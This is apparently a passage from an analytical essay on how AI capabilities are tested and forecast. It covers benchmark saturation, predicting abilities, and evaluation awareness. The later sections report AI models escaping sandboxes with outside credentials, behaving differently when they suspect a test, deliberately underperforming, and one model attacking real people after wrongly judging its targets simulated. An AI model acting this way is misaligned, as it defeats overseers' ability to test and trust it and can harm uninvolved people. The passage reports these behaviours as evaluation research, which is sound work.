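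METR's trial in November 2026 was more demanding because the models had to design new evaluations themselves. Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of the designs useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both statements can be true if the bar marks a competent proposal and a useful one has to be better than that. On this reading, the models have improved a good deal in a year but have not yet given METR an evaluation worth running. Since the newer models are already borderline, designing evaluations may itself become a saturated test within another year or so. That would help the supply of tests, but it would be worrying in most other respects.

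The deeper difficulty is knowing the right answer. A model can write a task that it can't solve by working backwards from the solution, so that testers know the answer for certain. For example, it can plant a flaw in a program and ask another model to find it. But the flaws a model plants may be easier to find than the ones programmers leave by accident, so a model that finds them might not do as well on real software.

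If the writer doesn't start from a solution, someone has to confirm that the task is possible and that the checker accepts every good solution. Faults can remain even after people have checked a test. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding about SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked benchmark of repairs to real software: many of the tasks that models often fail have checkers that reject working solutions. Such a fault could take weeks to find in a task near the limit of what experts can do. Writing tasks automatically therefore shifts much of the work to checking them, which still needs people.

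Generators that make tests easy to write also help developers, who can use them to produce thousands of practice tasks. If a team publishes its method, models may saturate both the original test and its next hundred versions. Akhtar and colleagues found little saturation among fully synthetic benchmarks so far, but those benchmarks are too recent for this to be reassuring.

### What is left after models pass the experts

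Once no human can do better than the model, a test designer can no longer get the answers from an expert. There are at least four ways around this.

Unsolved problems are one source of hard tests. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems is a set of unsolved mathematical problems whose solutions can be checked, and First Proof collects open problems from mathematicians and gives them to AI systems. A correct solution is about the strongest evidence of ability there is, because the system could not have copied it from its training data.

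That holds only once per problem. After someone publishes a solution, later models may have been trained on it, so a fair comparison requires giving all the models a fresh batch at the same time. Failures are much less informative. Some problems are open because they are extremely hard and others because few people have tried them, and nobody can tell which beforehand, so a score of three out of 20 has no clear meaning on a scale of difficulty. Problems with checkable solutions are also a special kind. Like chess, proof search has exact rules and a program can confirm success, and a system can be superhuman at it while remaining poor at work without those features.

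**Open-ended optimisation.** Tasks such as speeding up a training script need no fixed standard of success, because testers can compare each model with the one before. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which people with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the result that people with Claude Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Testers could compare the next model with Fable 5 in the same way, and so on.

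But a script's running time can't reach zero, so each further gain gets harder, and eventually the differences between models become too small to distinguish from noise. In METR's study of the NanoGPT speedrun, this had already happened to the apparent gains of two older models. The 1.8 figure also describes people and AI together on one script, and it might be much higher or lower on another.

**Contests between models.** If models play against each other, the test gets harder whenever the players improve. Chess uses Elo ratings for this, which predict results from the difference between two players:

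P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

A player rated 200 points higher should win about 76% of the time, and one rated 800 points higher about 99%. These ratings rank models well as long as some of them are close in strength. They don't measure any model's absolute strength, and a weakness that all the models share never shows up because no opponent exploits it.

Contests between models don't measure absolute ability, which is a serious drawback for safety. Suppose one model attacks a computer network and another defends it, and the attacker wins half the time. A year later both are far more capable, and the attacker still wins half the time. The contest would show no change, although the new attacker could break into almost every network that has an ordinary defence. To detect the change, evaluators would have to keep some old defenders to test new attackers against,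 and those tests would saturate like any other.

**Predicting text.** OpenAI has proposed comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text they haven't seen:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability given to each actual next token)

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives every correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Measuring it requires only fresh text, so nobody has to write tasks or mark answers. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the measure but objects that it covers only pretraining, the first stage of building a model, and that companies split up and select text differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. In OpenAI's own figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity despite being almost three years apart, because most of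 OpenAI's progress in that time came from training after pretraining. A lower perplexity also doesn't show which abilities came with it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the perplexity graph.

All four can show that one model is better than another long after exams stop working, so ranking models will probably remain possible for some time. They are much less useful for setting upper bounds on what a model can do. A model that fails to solve an open problem in mathematics, or loses a contest to a stronger model, may still be able to help with a weapon.

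### Will any 2026 test still rule out danger in mid-2027?

Chan forecasts that no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to do this, assuming that progress continues at its early 2026 pace. The pace has been more than fast enough, at least at Anthropic, where METR found that progress had nearly doubled in speed.

The saturation study can't settle the matter, because separating models is a different use of a test from showing the limits of what they can do. If the five best models score between 70% and 90% on a benchmark, it ranks them well but rules out very little. If their scores on a 400-question test run from 2% to 3%, the saturation index is 0.96, which counts as very high. Akhtar and colleagues would call that test stagnated, since the scores are nowhere near a natural ceiling. It can't rank the models, but it may suit a safety evaluator who wants to show their limits.

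To rule out a dangerous ability, a test needs tasks that anyone with the ability could do and that the model clearly fails after serious elicitation. Long software projects are the most promising candidates. If the horizon was 40 hours in autumn 2026 and doubles every three to 3.6 months, it will be roughly 230 to 320 hours by mid-2027. On curves like METR's, a model's success rate falls below 5% only once tasks are about five to 30 times as long as its horizon, depending on the curve's slope. The tasks would therefore have to take one person between seven months and nearly five years.

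Few benchmarks contain tasks that large. METR's November update has tasks far longer than its old limit of 30 hours, and MirrorCode includes programs of many millions of lines, so models may well still fail some of these in mid-2027. Such failures could support a claim that a model can't complete a very large software project by itself, but not that it can't carry out a damaging cyberattack, which might take a skilled person only weeks. For assessing biological weapons risk, quizzes and written exercises had lost much of their value by late 2024, when o1-preview came close to the experts on Lab-Bench.

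So the forecast will probably be right for hacking and for help with biological weapons. It is less certain for the full automation of AI research, which requires long projects and good judgment. Because Chan said "no benchmark", a single exception would refute it. The exception would have to be a benchmark from 2026 or earlier that the best models still clearly fail in July 2027, even after fine-tuning and with a good scaffold. Independent experts would also have to agree that any system with a particular dangerous ability could pass it. It would be best to name the benchmark and the ability now, since it is easy to find some failed test afterwards and argue that it was important. If progress slows sharply before July 2027, the forecast's condition will not have been met, and a test that models still fail would be little evidence for or against it.

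## Do past results predict what the next system can do?

Chan's forecast for mid-2027 extrapolates from past progress to systems that don't exist yet, and so does any plan for AGI. If such predictions are reliable, a platform can give months of warning before a dangerous ability arrives. Otherwise, people learn about the ability only when a model first shows it.

The easiest thing to predict is the next model's score on a test that older models have taken. It is harder to predict when models will cross a threshold, such as completing a month-long project, because a small error in the assumed pace adds up over time. Abilities that nobody has written a test for are the hardest to predict, since there are no earlier scores to extend. Second Thoughts points out that someone looking at speech-recognition scores in 2013 might have estimated the scores for 2015, but could not have known that reading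 comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016.

### Sudden abilities and the choice of score

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. It lists tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which models did no better than chance up to a certain size and then improved sharply. Anyone extrapolating from the small models' scores would have predicted no improvement.

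In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the scoring. A test that gives credit only for a completely correct answer hides progress on parts of the answer. When they used measures that give partial credit, much of the improvement looked gradual.

Suppose a task has 100 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent. The chance of finishing is the per-step accuracy raised to the power of 100.

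| Accuracy per step | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% |
| 97% | 5% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

A model whose accuracy per step rises from 90% to 97% has eliminated most of its mistakes, but it still almost never finishes a long task. After the next two improvements, it almost always finishes.

The jump still matters to anyone who needs the whole task done. Schaeffer and colleagues offer a way to predict it by measuring accuracy on each step, but the measurements must be very precise. On a 100-step task, if the accuracy per step is 99.5% and testers measure 99%, they will predict a success rate of 37% when the true rate is 61%. Agents can also correct their mistakes, so a model that gets better at checking its work may improve faster than the formula predicts. Finding a measure that rises gradually is also much easier after the jump, when everyone knows which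 ability to look for, than before it.

### Surges or a rising tide

A later version of the dispute concerns ordinary work. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake human workers* (2026) contrasts "crashing waves", in which models go from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding within a few years, with a "rising tide" of steadier improvement. It cites METR's work as evidence that waves happen. The MIT researchers examined thousands of real-world tasks and found success rates rising quickly but smoothly, so waves seem to be the exception.

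The same kind of curve can describe a tide or a wave, depending on its slope and the pace of progress. On METR's curve, going from 5% to 95% success at a given task length takes about ten doublings of the time horizon if the slope is 0.6, and about five if it is 1.2. If the horizon doubles every seven months, that takes nearly six years at the lower slope and nearly three at the higher one. If it doubles every four months, it takes a little over three years and less than two, respectively. OpenAI's internal success rates for October 2026 imply a slope of only about 0.45, which favours the tide, at least for research tasks at that company.

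A smooth average can also hide abrupt changes in single tasks. GPT-5 either always succeeded or always failed on many of METR's tasks, so later progress may consist largely of tasks moving from constant failure to constant success. An employer with thousands of varied tasks would see gradual improvement, but a safety evaluator worried about one particular task could still see a sudden jump.

### Predicting the next score

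Developers have had the clearest success when predicting how their own models will perform. According to its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss (the logarithm of its perplexity) from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It also predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from much smaller models. But larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones on a task that asked whether a bet had been wise, regardless of its outcome, and GPT-4 reversed that trend. Predictions from smaller models also assume that the developer trains the large model in much the same way.

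Outsiders also have to guess the methods and the spending. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares 2025 results with forecasts from 421 people, most of whom were fairly new to AI and expected rapid progress.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
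| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were good for a year of fast change, though they were more accurate on average than individually. Across the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the forecasts averaged 62.5% and the results averaged 69%, but the forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. Some forecasters expected developers to withhold high hacking scores to avoid scrutiny, so they were predicting what companies would publish as well as what models could do.

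The same people did worse on questions about danger. Their median probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, averages the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. These forecasts score 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill. The largest miss was the 30% forecast for weapons. Many forecasters correctly doubted that models would invent new kinds of weapon, but overlooked how much models could help people with only basic training.

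Earlier forecasters did worse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on predictions made by 169 people in 2022, some of them subject experts and others "superforecasters" with excellent records on other topics. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four AI benchmarks, the experts gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

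Individual forecasters in that tournament also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. This only weakly supports extending AI trends, because the 38 questions settled so far also covered topics such as energy and nuclear weapons, where little changed. Forecasters who were accurate about the short term didn't lean towards any particular view of the long-term risks.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* introduced a similar survey for this year, on benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up research. Most of its questions can't be settled before the year ends.

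### Predicting a date

METR intended its time horizon partly for predicting dates. METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, and CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* found that leading models in 2025 reached the projected horizons one to three months early. The title of a later forum post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, gives a much faster pace, or a doubling every three and a half months.

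A forecast of when horizons will reach a working month, about 167 hours, shows how much this matters. The starting point is METR's February 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

| Horizon in February 2026 | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 35 months | 20 months |
| 12 hours | 27 months | 15 months |
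| 66 hours | 9 months | 5 months |

The answers run from July 2026 to early 2029, even though all of them use METR's figures. The middle row can now be checked against a later model. Seven months after that row's starting figure, a four-month doubling time would have put the horizon at 40 hours, and a seven-month one at 24. GPT-6 Astra, released that September, reached about a working week by Faisal's account, which is close to the faster trend's prediction. Some of that must be luck, given how uncertain the starting figure was, but it is a good result for a method as crude as extending a line.

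Trend lines predict less accurately when the pace of progress changes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Extending the earlier trend would have predicted little more than half of the later progress. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. These may not be independent confirmations of a speedup, since *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* suggests that a measurement error common to both scales could have produced both changes.

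Epoch AI found no acceleration in an index built from WeirdML, a test that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers haven't concentrated their recent training on such conditions. If that explains the difference, the acceleration seen on other measures came largely from what developers chose to train models to do, which outsiders usually learn about late.

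The pace changed again in 2026. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, a result that surprised its own team, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz adds that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year. The top of Greenblatt's range matches the bottom of METR's, so his forecast may not be badly wrong, but METR's central estimate is far above it.

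The trend also depends on which models are included. Marcus argued that Claude Mythos Preview was not far off the trend on Epoch AI's index, when others feared that it had broken METR's chart. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone can be read as showing a one-time jump with Mythos and no change in the underlying pace. That reading no longer works when Anthropic's unreleased models are included, and the estimated speed-up is then about 1.9 times.

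Forecast dates for AGI depend as much on the definition as on the pace of progress. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a large survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Even with the same definition, the wording of the question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. They also note that few of the field's forecasts have been resolved, which makes it hard to learn whose methods work.

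A forecast can be hard to grade even after the predicted date has passed. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI research speeding itself up. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* concludes that AI sped up AI software research less in 2025 than the forecasters had predicted. The main reason it gives is that they had misjudged the speedup at the start of that year and have since revised their estimate. By late 2026, Mowshowitz judged METR's findings at Anthropic to be several months ahead of the scenario.

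### Holes in the public record

Forecasts based on dates alone could be improved by looking at how ability grows with the computing power used in training, since companies plan their data centres years ahead. Costa (2026) tried this in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* but found that the public data were not good enough.

Of the 62 AI systems in Costa's sample, which ends on 12 August 2026, only seven have both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. All 35 open-weight models have a compute estimate, but none has a horizon. Most of the 27 closed models have a horizon, but 19 of them lack a compute estimate, including every closed model from 2026. A line fitted to these seven systems would be weak evidence about today's leading systems, because companies stopped disclosing compute as their models became more capable.

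Costa also checked how well METR's old horizons translate into the new ones. Among the seven models compared, a tenfold difference between two horizons on the original tasks becomes about a 16-fold difference on the revised tasks, with a 95% range from about 10 to 25. A forecaster who joins the two series without correcting for this will mistake part of the effect of changing the test for faster progress. METR would need about 31 models tested on both versions to reliably detect a distortion half that size.

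The third problem is that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the record come from METR. If METR's tasks share a flaw, it affects most of the evidence, and the 52 results provide much less reassurance than 52 independent ones would.

Costa chose the 62 systems for this analysis, so the percentages don't describe all evaluations. Costa doesn't rule out forecasting. A forecast can be sound if it specifies the test and version and allows for errors in joining different versions. The four-month trend happened to work in 2026 without these precautions, but nobody could have relied on it beforehand.

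### The break in pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI released a kind of data that had not been public before. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the loss of OpenAI's models on the company's own code after pretraining. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and it is below 0.8 for the latest models.

The two losses look close together because they are logarithms averaged over single tokens. A loss of 0.91 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 40%, and a loss of 0.76 raises this to 47%. Over a passage of 100 tokens, these small advantages multiply, as in the 100-step example, and the model with the lower loss gives the whole passage a probability about three million times higher.

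METR calculated from OpenAI's data that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. This was unexpected because, under the usual scaling laws, each further reduction takes more computing power than the last. OpenAI attributes the faster fall mostly to long-running research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to AI's own contributions. The mathematician and philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but mentions two possible causes of such an artefact, a small amount of test data and a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. That change came between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, though, so it can't easily explain a break in 2026.

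A forecaster who had seen these data at the end of 2025 would probably have wrongly predicted little change in 2026, because the loss had barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The larger GPT-4.5 was the main evidence that OpenAI could reduce the loss further.

Pachocki writes that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, which nobody could have known in advance. Pachocki predicts further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and warns that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

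Mowshowitz also questions whether the lower loss caused the jump in mathematics. Everything about the models was improving at once, so the two would have coincided anyway. Results from other developers could help settle this. Microsoft measured a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model using OpenAI's data and tokens, close to the loss of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. If models from different companies gain the same abilities at the same loss despite different later training, loss will be a much better guide to abilities than it is now. Progress will also become harder to interpret as loss nears its minimum, because real text always contains some unpredictability and nobody knows how much. OpenAI expects ever smaller reductions in loss to bring ever larger gains as models approach that minimum.

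### Did earlier tests foreshadow the proofs of autumn 2026?

Mathematics had more tests than almost any other subject, so it is a good case for checking whether test results predicted later ability. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that in 2021 an OpenAI model scored 55% on simple word problems and a group of children aged nine to 12 scored 60%. By July 2025, AI had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

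It was clear that AI was getting better at mathematics, but not how far it still had to go. In January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt judged AI's work on unsolved problems to be at "about the level of a contest problem". Alberto (2026), in *The Month AI Conquered Math*, considers this judgment obsolete by May, when an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points in a plane that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. In early August OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems, which a version of Astra had found using about $2,000 worth of tokens.

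On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by a single internal model. According to Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with one standard prompt, and each solution took three hours' worth of computing on average. The results included solutions to 90 of the 500 most important open problems on one list, and a proof of a long-sought weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The same model had probably also produced OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. On 26 October OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, must grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Many computer scientists had assumed the hypothesis in their proofs. Anthropic posted its own refutation, so the ability wasn't confined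 to one company's model.

Forecasters had not expected this so soon. A year earlier, the experts on a Forecasting Research Institute panel gave a median probability of 20.4% that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. In an undated snapshot of Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035, although they were predicting when an AI working independently would produce a proof that was published in a journal.

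The panel's conditions were also strict, because the Clay Mathematics Institute must recognise the solution and waits at least two years after publication to do so. For this reason Dan Mayland, a superforecaster whom Reynolds interviewed in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, gave only 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030. The 2% will almost certainly prove a good forecast, but anyone who took it as the chance that AI would be able to solve the problem by 2027 would have been badly misled.

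Mayland said "I don't know" when asked whether mathematics benchmarks were a useful guide to the Millennium problems. Forecasters had predicted the FrontierMath score for the end of 2025 to within a point, so the difficulty was working out what such a score meant for unsolved problems. By spring 2026, the olympiad tests were close to saturated and could no longer be used to measure how far the best models exceeded them.

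Tests that used unsolved problems gave a better warning. When Epoch AI launched its collection *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, it said AI would probably soon solve problems no human had solved. By summer, AI had solved two problems in the collection, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026). The Erdős result in May, five months before the October release, contradicted what most mathematicians believed, as did the later refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Astra's ten solutions in August included new results in theoretical computer science.

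But the failures on those tests were nearly useless as a guide. According to Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI's Noam Brown said in August that the company had tried other major problems without success, including Millennium problems. About two months later, OpenAI had a proof for one of them. In hindsight, Brown's comment that OpenAI hadn't spent much on each problem was more useful than the failures themselves.

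Some of the apparent jump may have come from people finally trying these problems on models. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* objects that OpenAI announced the Erdős result without showing that older models couldn't have found it. A skilled mathematician then got GPT-5.5 Pro, which was already on sale, to reproduce it. Hints or the knowledge that a solution existed may have helped, so this doesn't prove that the model could have made the discovery alone. After the August release, two other available models also proved one of the ten results. If a platform had regularly given every new model a few hundred open problems, its results would probably have revealed the ability earlier, and would show how much of the change came from the newer models.

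Mathematicians who had followed this closely still disagreed about what would come next. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on July interviews with more than 20 of them. Many expected AI to keep complementing human talent. But Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, was confident that it would very shortly be superhuman at what professional mathematicians do, and developments over the next three months favoured his view.

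### Would a biology test catch a jump?

In November 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher risk threshold for biology, which concerns help with novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that tests of this kind would detect a sudden jump in capability in advance.

Broad trends have held up well, which is the best argument against this doubt. The survey's average forecast for 2025 was off by less than seven points, and the four-month doubling time gave almost exactly the right horizon for Astra. Sudden jumps were rare among the real-world tasks the MIT researchers studied. If biology follows the general trend, evaluators should have several months' warning before a model far below the threshold today crosses it.

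However, these successes were in predicting averages, and the threshold depends on a single ability. The survey's average was accurate partly because errors in opposite directions offset each other, and its two worst errors about danger, on hacking scores and the weapons rating, were both underestimates. Progress in mathematics shows how quickly AI can improve in a single field, even one with excellent tests. Mowshowitz's doubt is therefore well founded for biology, which has fewer tests and where quizzes stopped being informative in 2024.

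AI may progress more slowly in biology than in mathematics. A computer can check a proof in minutes, so a model can practise on millions of problems, but many biological ideas take weeks of laboratory work to check. This delay makes an equally abrupt jump in biology less likely. It offers less protection when the danger comes from explaining known methods to beginners, because that requires no new discovery. The forecasters for 2025 underestimated this kind of help.

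A test run after training but before release may still catch a jump in ability early enough to add safeguards, but too late to decide whether to train the model or to protect it from theft during training. For earlier warning, evaluators could score each step of a dangerous task separately and watch for models that do nearly all of them well, since the last few improvements can change the overall result most. They could also record the score they expect on each step before a new model finishes training. If several generations of models stayed close to those predictions, there would be much less reason to share Mowshowitz's doubt. If the score on one step was far from the prediction while the average stayed on trend, that would be the kind of failure Mowshowitz has in mind.

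## Do systems behave under test as they do in use?

A test before release gives useful warning only if the model behaves much the same way after release. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models were more often distinguishing tests from real use and exploiting loopholes in the tests, so testers could miss dangerous abilities. The conditions can also differ, since users may later give a model more time and better tools than the testers did.

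### Measuring evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes an early case from 2024 in which Claude 3 Opus found planted text and guessed that someone had put it there as a joke or to check whether it was paying attention.

The most direct way to measure a model's awareness of being tested is to show it transcripts from tests and from real use and ask which are which. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best of nine models reached an AUROC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents, where guessing scores 0.5. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) adds that the best model still did worse than a simple human baseline.

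*Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out that the early studies all relied on direct questions such as "Does this look like a test?" These questions show what a model can work out when someone raises the possibility, but the same model might never think of it on its own during a task.

Evaluators can count how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it might be being tested. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits in 2025, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. This method misses any suspicion that the model doesn't write down.

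Researchers look inside the model for signs that it recognizes a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes probes that separated test prompts from real ones in all six models examined, with an AUROC above 0.7. But a probe may be detecting something incidental, such as tidier formatting in the tests, and even if the model does distinguish tests from real use internally, that may not affect its behavior.

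Suppressing a model's ability to tell tests from real use is a better check. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes how Anthropic tried this on Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. When researchers suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model voiced less suspicion and misbehaved more. Some of its good behaviour in tests therefore seems to have depended on recognising that it was being tested. But the same features might also help a model notice harmful requests, in which case suppressing them would make it behave worse in real use too.

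### The figures for Claude Mythos 5.2

For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic had an investigator review each audit transcript using tools that read the model's internal state, and a judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). A score of 6 or more means that the readouts link awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

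The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, reports a much higher figure in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. The two figures are compatible because the tests were different and a model can consider the possibility without acting on it. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

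cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in direction or in size. A model might refuse a harmful request because it suspects a test, or do something reckless because it thinks nobody real will suffer. Both would count towards the 43%.

The missing information matters for one of Anthropic's most encouraging results. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. A model could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

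Awareness of being tested might explain this improvement. Suppose that a model never breaks out when awareness shapes its choices, and that the audit percentages also apply to the sandbox. In every 100 runs, awareness would then have shaped the choices of Mythos 5.1 in 35 and those of Mythos 5.2 in 43. Mythos 5.1 would have broken out in 21 of its other 65 runs, or 32%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 of its other 57, or about 5%, so almost all of the improvement would be real. But if awareness held Mythos 5.2 back in 96% of runs, the model would have broken out in 3.1 of the other four, or 78%. Both calculations are rough, but they show how much the result depends on the number that cheema wants Anthropic to measure.

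### What a stated suspicion shows

A model's suspicion that it is being tested may have little effect on its behaviour, but some evaluators think a test is nearly worthless if the model often voices that suspicion. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, received early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and found that they voiced it so often that Apollo didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. That judgement was reasonable, because the work showing that suspicion may have little effect came later.

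*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares six models' decisions in a safety test with similar decisions in real use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the test checked whether agents respect warnings they come across during a task, and the real cases came from anonymised Codex records. Infobae also reports that the models' outputs expressed suspicion of being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

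These six models behaved worse when they suspected a test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, whereas people usually worry that models will behave better. This is probably because some of them misunderstood the test's purpose. They thought it was checking whether they would resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, so ignoring the warning looked like the right answer. Models succeeded in 22.8% of the attempts in which they guessed this wrong purpose, compared with 61.3% of those in which they guessed the right one.

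Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Saying only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference to the success rate, but naming the right or the wrong purpose moved it substantially in opposite directions. The test cases matched real ones only approximately, and six models are a small sample. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a model's idea of what a test rewards matters more than its awareness of being tested.

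OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use. A platform could therefore have used the test to rank the models, even though it badly underestimated how often they respect warnings.

In a small experiment, Claude Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, showed the more familiar pattern of behaving better when told it was being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put the model in a honeypot, an environment with a tempting shortcut planted in it, and it took the shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when a line at the start of the prompt described the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. Because the added line specified what the benchmark measures, the result fits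 the finding that purpose matters most. peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days and used one environment, very tentative.

Older models mostly changed their behavior less between the two settings. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had compliance rates that differed by more than 1%. It also cites evidence that models are more sensitive to safety tests than to tests of ability. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that models can sometimes underperform on purpose when told to, but that the UK AISI had not yet seen them try it spontaneously.

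A model can also be wrong when it suspects that it is being tested, and in real use, where tests are rare, it nearly always is. Suppose a model suspects a test in 80% of tests and 10% of real tasks, and one task in a thousand is a test. Out of 100,000 tasks, it will rightly suspect 80 and wrongly suspect 9,990.

A model that mistakes real targets for simulated ones can be dangerous. In July 2026, during one of the UK AISI's hacking tests, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software they rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly,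 that an attack would harm real people.

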